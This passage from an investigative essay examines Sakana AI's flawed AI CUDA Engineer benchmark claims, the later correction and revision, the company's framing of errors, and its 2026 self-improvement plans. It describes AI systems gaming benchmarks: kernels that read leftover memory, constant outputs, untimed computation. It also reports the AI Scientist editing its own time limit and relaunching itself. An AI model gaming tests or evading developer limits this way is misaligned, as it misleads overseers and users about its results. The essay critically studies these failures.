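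Seven months after the release, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published a fuller revision under a new title, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran an updated system on the 200 KernelBench tasks that cover single operations and short sequences of operations. The average speedup was 3.13x, well ahead of a rival model trained specifically to write kernels, but they found that most of this advantage came from loopholes in the benchmark. After they removed the contaminated tasks, the average fell to 1.49x.

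They excluded nearly 90 of the 200 tasks. Some had outputs so close to zero that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer, and others had outputs that hardly changed with the input. But most were excluded only because a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged their PyTorch code inefficient. A stricter or looser filter would have produced a different average, so 1.49x is a reasonable but imprecise estimate.

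The list of excluded tasks includes every task for which the February paper highlighted a speedup above 10x over ordinary PyTorch. It includes Conv3d-GroupNorm-Mean, diagonal matrix multiplication, and a task that reduces its data to one number per position and then applies softmax. Softmax turns a set of numbers into shares that add up to 1, so the share of a single number is always 1. The new system found a kernel for this task that writes the same constant everywhere, for a speedup of 124x. That kernel alone adds 0.6 to the average speedup over 200 tasks.

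The two papers' main results look almost identical, but the second does not confirm the first:

| | February 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.52x | 1.49x |
| Statistic | Median | Average |
| Tasks | 186 of 250, those where a kernel at least matched PyTorch | 200 minus the contaminated ones |
| Larger architectures | Included | Left out |
| Language models | o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o | o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 |

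Newer models should write better kernels, so the February system might well have scored lower on the September tasks, but nobody appears to have published a test of this.

The September paper also introduced robust-kbench, the team's replacement for KernelBench. It checks each kernel with several sets of starting weights and several input sizes, so that a kernel tailored to one test should fail on the others. It measures running time in more than one way. Its tasks come from practical uses, such as recognising handwritten digits or running Llama, Meta's language model, and some include the backward pass that the February work left out.

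On these tests, the system achieved speedups of up to 2.5x on the forward pass and smaller ones on the backward pass. Lange and colleagues also tried the kernels on input sizes the search had not used. A kernel for a ResNet block kept its advantage, but the kernels for two simpler operations lost speed. A gain on the benchmark may therefore disappear when a user's data has a different shape.

The new system also has language models check each kernel for compilation, memory and numerical errors before it reaches the GPU. The models were right between 73% and 82% of the time. This screening raised the share of working forward-pass kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%, which saves GPU time, but it is too unreliable to replace the test on the GPU. The varied tests do more to prevent the kind of error the company made in February.

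The announcement's old web address now leads to Sakana AI's abstract of the September paper, so a reader who follows a link from a February 2025 news story will find the new benchmark instead of the claim of 10 to 100 times speedups.

### Weaknesses beyond Sakana AI

Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created KernelBench, made many of the same points about the benchmark in its account of version 0.1. The cheats it lists as most common include empty kernels that pass because the memory still holds the right answer. Other models called PyTorch's own operations instead of writing CUDA, wrote a kernel and never used it, or ran the computation where the timer did not measure it. The lab warns that new exploits keep appearing after it fixes the old ones and advises people to inspect any high-scoring kernel by hand.

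The benchmark's speedups could also be misleading for kernels that did not cheat. Tri Dao, who created the widely used FlashAttention kernel, found that dozens of tasks ran for only microseconds on an H100. Starting a kernel can take longer than running such a short task, so the measured speedup is a poor guide to the quality of the code. The team enlarged the tasks to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. One of them, which sets negative numbers to zero, now takes about 530 times as long. The team also repaired sequences of operations that cancelled themselves out, such as a softmax that always returned 1.

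Sakana AI was therefore not alone in trusting a weak benchmark, but it had some warning, since its researchers cited METR's filtering in their paper. The problem also continued after their correction. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel, written by the company's agent, with an apparent speedup of 104x on a KernelBench task. The kernel was reading leftover garbage from memory, and it passed every check until the team tested whether repeated runs gave the same result.

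More recent results are impressive but far below 100x. The software company Cursor, working with Nvidia, let a team of agents spend three weeks writing kernels for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Across 235 problems, the agents achieved an average speedup of 38%, using the geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few extreme values.

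## How Ito and the company presented the releases and corrections

In the six months between the two releases, Ito spoke in public often, though more about building an AI company in Japan than about either system. On 19 November 2024 he gave a lecture in Tokyo on "How to build AI, how to build an AI company", according to the University of Tokyo's *The 4th Science and Technology Seminar* (2024). On 6 December he gave a talk on the AI Scientist at another Tokyo event, according to a photo caption in *Can Tokyo be a global hub for AI development?* (2025), a Japan Science and Technology Agency interview with Ito. The caption doesn't describe what he said.

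### The ministry committee, 13 February 2025

A week before the CUDA release, Sakana AI presented itself to a METI committee on start-up policy. On the slides, which METI (2025) published, the company describes the AI Scientist as "workflow automation technology" and adds that *Nature* had featured it as a groundbreaking use of language models and agents. This description is far more modest than the one in the launch post, "the first comprehensive system for fully automatic scientific discovery". It is also close to Takagi and Maruyama's earlier argument that the system carried out a predefined workflow. *Nature* had featured the system in a news article in August 2024, but did not publish the research itself until March 2026.

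According to the full minutes, METI's *第６回 産業構造審議会 イノベーション・環境分科会 イノベーション小委員会 議事録* (2025), Ito was absent when these slides were presented. A manager named Taniguchi introduced the company and the AI Scientist, and the committee then watched a recorded video from Ito. The summary minutes, METI's *第６回 産業構造審議会 イノベーション・環境分科会 イノベーション小委員会 議事要旨* (2025), nevertheless credit Ito with the presentation.

Taniguchi told the committee that the system writes papers entirely automatically, from the idea through experiments, criticism and rewriting to the finished manuscript. He said it had attracted a lot of attention and that Sakana AI, which had not yet started doing business, planned to use the technology commercially. He did not mention the invented results or the edited time limits.

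In his video, Ito answered the ministry's questions about start-ups with global reach and did not name the AI Scientist. He said that about half of the company's engineers came from abroad, and that it attracted them by showing results as well as a vision. He had deliberately approached Silicon Valley investors first, to set a price on the technology, then Nvidia, as an endorsement, and then Japan's three largest banks and leading companies from other industries. He also asked the government to become an early customer, including in defence, because companies built on long research struggle to find private customers quickly.

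### The interview published in March 2025

JST published its interview with Ito on 7 March 2025, two weeks after the CUDA correction. Ito does not mention the episode, but this is no evidence that he avoided the subject, because the interview seems to date from December 2024. In it, he describes a change in AI research "around the middle of this year" and looks ahead to 2025, and the interviewer mentions that Ito has sat on a Tokyo government council "since December". The English text is a translation of an article from the Japanese site Science Portal. Another Japanese site, Lab BRAINS, carries what looks like the opening of the original among news items about events in autumn 2024.

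Ito credited the company's quick success partly to "vision management", his term for giving researchers a direction that is "different but not too different" from the mainstream. He said Sakana AI tries to be six months ahead of other companies, not three years. While others made their models bigger, it questioned whether bigger was better and, by his account, started work on agents and reasoning before anyone else. The translation has at least one mistake, since it says Ito spent 11 years at the World Bank when he joined in 2011. The idea is Ito's own, though, because in the METI video he spoke in Japanese of staying half a step ahead of the trend.

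Ito thinks in terms of a portfolio because any one direction may fail. If the founders see ten promising areas, they recruit one expert for each and hope that one produces a breakthrough. To persuade people to join, the company needs a vision "weird" enough to stand out from OpenAI's and a success story that proves the vision is "on the mark".

This gives the company a reason to announce its results prominently. The AI Scientist's launch post was also a job advertisement and ended with an invitation to anyone who wanted "to make the AI that improves AI". But a public failure can undo the effect of a success. Shane Gu, the researcher who criticised the lack of basic testing in February 2025, also wrote in the post collected on Scrapbox that a company unable to do basic evaluation was unlikely to develop good products, which in his view take a hundred times as much care as research.

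Ito also described open source as a world of "give and take". He said the AI Scientist and Evolutionary Model Merge, the company's method for combining existing models, both use features that other people created, so the company willingly releases its own work to the public right away. Because Sakana AI had released the code and the CUDA kernels, nostalgebraist could question the story about the time limits, and users of X could show that the kernels were wrong.

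Ito separated a vision for developing AI from a vision for using it, and thought it a common mistake to force the two together. He warned that disappointment would spread through the whole industry if companies failed to find good uses for AI, but that considering only uses might stop "Nobel Prize-level" research before it got anywhere. The founders therefore divided the roles among themselves. Ito also wanted governments to help by using AI themselves, and gave visa screening in the Netherlands as an example. He did not discuss the disappointment that follows when a company overstates its results, though that warning would have been more useful two months later.

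Ito appears to have made no public comment, in Japanese or English, on the edited time limits or the CUDA correction, though it is hard to be certain because, according to JST, he was giving interviews and speeches daily. The explanations came from the company's X account, Ha and the researchers.

### "Bloopers"

Sakana AI mentions the AI Scientist's code edits twice in its launch post. In the introduction, it includes them among the "interesting and unexpected things" the system does to increase its chance of success. In a later section, headed "The AI Scientist Bloopers", it describes the script that kept launching itself and the extended time limit, shows screenshots of both, and refers readers to the paper for the safety implications. It leaves out the run that filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

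The heading's tone doesn't fit the rest of the post, although it is easy to defend. Nobody had been harmed, and outsiders would probably not have learned of the edits if the company had kept quiet. But a few paragraphs later, the company warns that a system like this, with access to an automated biology laboratory, could create dangerous viruses without its overseer intending it. It concludes that researchers must "immediately prioritize" learning to align such systems, meaning to make them act safely and in line with human values. If the matter is that urgent, the post should have used a more serious heading for an AI system getting around a limit its developers set.

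The explanation under the heading is a bigger problem than the joke. The company writes that the system "occasionally tries to increase its chance of success", which presents the edits as a strategy. The explanation omits the prompt, which may have led the model to add the launch command, and does not say who put the time limit where the system could edit it. The company also writes that sandboxing can mitigate "these issues". A sandbox can cap storage and stop runaway copies, but it does not prevent a program from changing a number in a file it has permission to edit.

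### "Cheat" and "our oversight"

In February 2025 the company had more to lose, because the fault had undermined the main claim of the release. Sakana AI began its 22 February statement, reproduced on Scrapbox, by saying that combining evolutionary search with language models is powerful but can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox". It thanked readers such as @main_horse for discovering that the system "had found a way to 'cheat'". It then promised to revise the paper and discuss reward hacking, and apologised deeply "for our oversight".

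There is a good case that this response was prompt and open. The statement came about two days after the release. The company named the person who had caught the error, apologised without conditions and said that its results would change, as well as its description of them. It also published the fuller revision it had promised, although that took seven months. Its account of the fault was not unusual either. Clark wrote in Import AI, under the heading "Fun stuff – reward hacking", that the AI system had found a way to cheat the evaluation.

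Some of the Japanese criticism was also unfair. In a headline linked from Scrapbox, WirelessWire News asked whether Sakana had been "fishing" (Japanese slang for baiting people) all along. @kyo_takano, who had defended the team's evaluation method, objected that a mistake did not justify calling the work a "joke paper" or a "malicious lie". The published record contains no sign that the company knew its numbers were wrong when it released them.

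The statement can be criticized first for its order, since it opens with the power of the method and the ingenuity of the system and leaves the company's own failure to the end. The company also does not say that its claim of 10 to 100 times speedups was wrong. "Verification sandbox" is a flattering name for the evaluation code, because it suggests that the system broke through a barrier, when the fault was in a test that gave the wrong answer. Beyer, whose criticism Kowatek reposted, criticized the team rather than the system.

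"Cheat" also implies an intention that nobody has shown. The system's search kept the fastest kernel that passed the check. A language model could have written a kernel with an ordinary bug that filled in only half of the output, while leftover memory happened to supply the rest. That kernel would have passed and looked very fast, so the search would have favoured it without any model knowing about the memory. This would still be reward hacking, which does not require intent, but readers told that the system cheated will probably imagine something cleverer.

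Ha also used the word, according to Techmeme's summary of his remarks to Nikkei Asia. In a 24 February update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Halfacree described the company's statement as an admission that the system "may still cheat at benchmarks".

On balance, the company accepted responsibility, and faster than many would have. Its statement included the words "our oversight", so the charge that it shifted the blame is too strong. But the wording made the error sound like a by-product of a powerful system, when a simple comparison with the GPU's top speed would have exposed it. The company had described the AI Scientist's edits in much the same way. In both cases, it focused on what the system tried to do and said little about how its staff had set it up.

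### The replaced web page

Sakana AI replaced the February 2025 announcement on its English page with the abstract of the September paper by Lange and colleagues. The page links to the preprint and to a Japanese version, but has no correction notice or mention of the original claim. In the abstract, Lange and colleagues criticise "existing" benchmarks for their "exploitable loopholes" but do not mention that such a loophole had misled the company.

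Replacing the wrong numbers was reasonable, since people still follow old links and should not find a false claim there. But a short dated note could have explained what changed and why. Without one, the main public records of the correction are the posts on X, other people's copies of those posts, and the acknowledgement in the revised February paper.

### The Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, June 2026

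By 2026 the AI Scientist had become central to the company's plans. In June, Sakana AI announced a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab in Tokyo. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. The company plans to build models designed for use as agents, use them to run an AI Scientist, and have it build better models. It argues that this is possible with modest computing power, which would let countries such as Japan compete with those that have the largest data centres.

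The announcement lists six earlier projects that led to the lab. One is the AI Scientist, described as a "landmark system" that culminated in the *Nature* paper. Others include the Darwin Gödel Machine, a set of agents that rewrite their own code, and ALE-Agent, which beat 804 human participants in a programming contest. The AI CUDA Engineer is not on the list, although a system that uses AI to make AI run faster would seem to belong there. An ITmedia headline from the day of the system's release, linked on Scrapbox, presents it as AI improving AI, with the goal of a million-fold gain in efficiency.

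The two episodes are easier to recognise in the part about safety. Sakana AI writes that it has learned from two years of work how such systems fail. Some "pass benchmarks but fail in deployment", and some agents "find shortcuts around the constraints they were given". The company names no projects, but the first description fits the CUDA kernels and the second fits the edited time limits. It now treats these failures as "the central engineering problem" of the field, which is a much more serious description than its earlier "Bloopers".

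*AIs that program themselves*, from the German outlet heise, reports that Sakana AI has also committed to publishing openly, including negative results, and to building its self-improvement loops with verifiable safety mechanisms. heise contrasts this with Anthropic, which had warned that people could lose control of AI that develops itself and had called for a coordinated slowdown. Sakana AI plans to keep building and make the loop safer. That will be demanding, because in the third stage of its plan, agents are to write, benchmark and verify the code of the models they run on. An error in the benchmark could then affect the next generation of models as well as the published numbers.

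Ha described the same plan at the company's symposium in October 2026, where Ito was not among the listed speakers. Ha also recalled having an AI design a two-legged robot and the network that controlled it about ten years earlier. When he limited the robot's size and energy use, the AI produced a small machine that walked like an insect. Without limits, it produced a giant robot with no brain that fell over in the direction of the goal. In Sakana AI's report of the talk, Ha uses this to argue that intelligence comes from constraints. The story is also an example of reward hacking, though he did not present it as one.

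### Ito's roles in 2026

Ito's public work in 2026 moved towards government. In July he became a founding member of the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of about 40 leaders from government, business and international organisations that the ITU set up. Marc Benioff of Salesforce co-chairs it, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia is a member. In its announcement, Sakana AI (2026) says that the commission aims to strengthen trust, support responsible innovation and spread the benefits of AI widely, and that the company will contribute to "a trusted and responsible AI ecosystem".

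These are the company's words, and the announcement does not quote Ito. His profile on the ITU's site mentions his part in discussions of AI governance and describes Fugu, a Sakana product that coordinates several AI models. The profile does not state his views or mention the AI Scientist or the AI CUDA Engineer.

In November Sakana AI set up a subsidiary for defence and intelligence work, Sakana Defense, with Ito as its chief executive. He had asked the METI committee for government contracts in that field nearly two years earlier. The company says the work requires strong governance "grounded in national security" and strict protection of classified information. That leaves less room for the give and take Ito had praised in his interview. Taniguchi had already told METI that some of the company's work would stay private once clients were using it. Outsiders found the CUDA error by running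 the published kernels, but they will not be able to run classified software.
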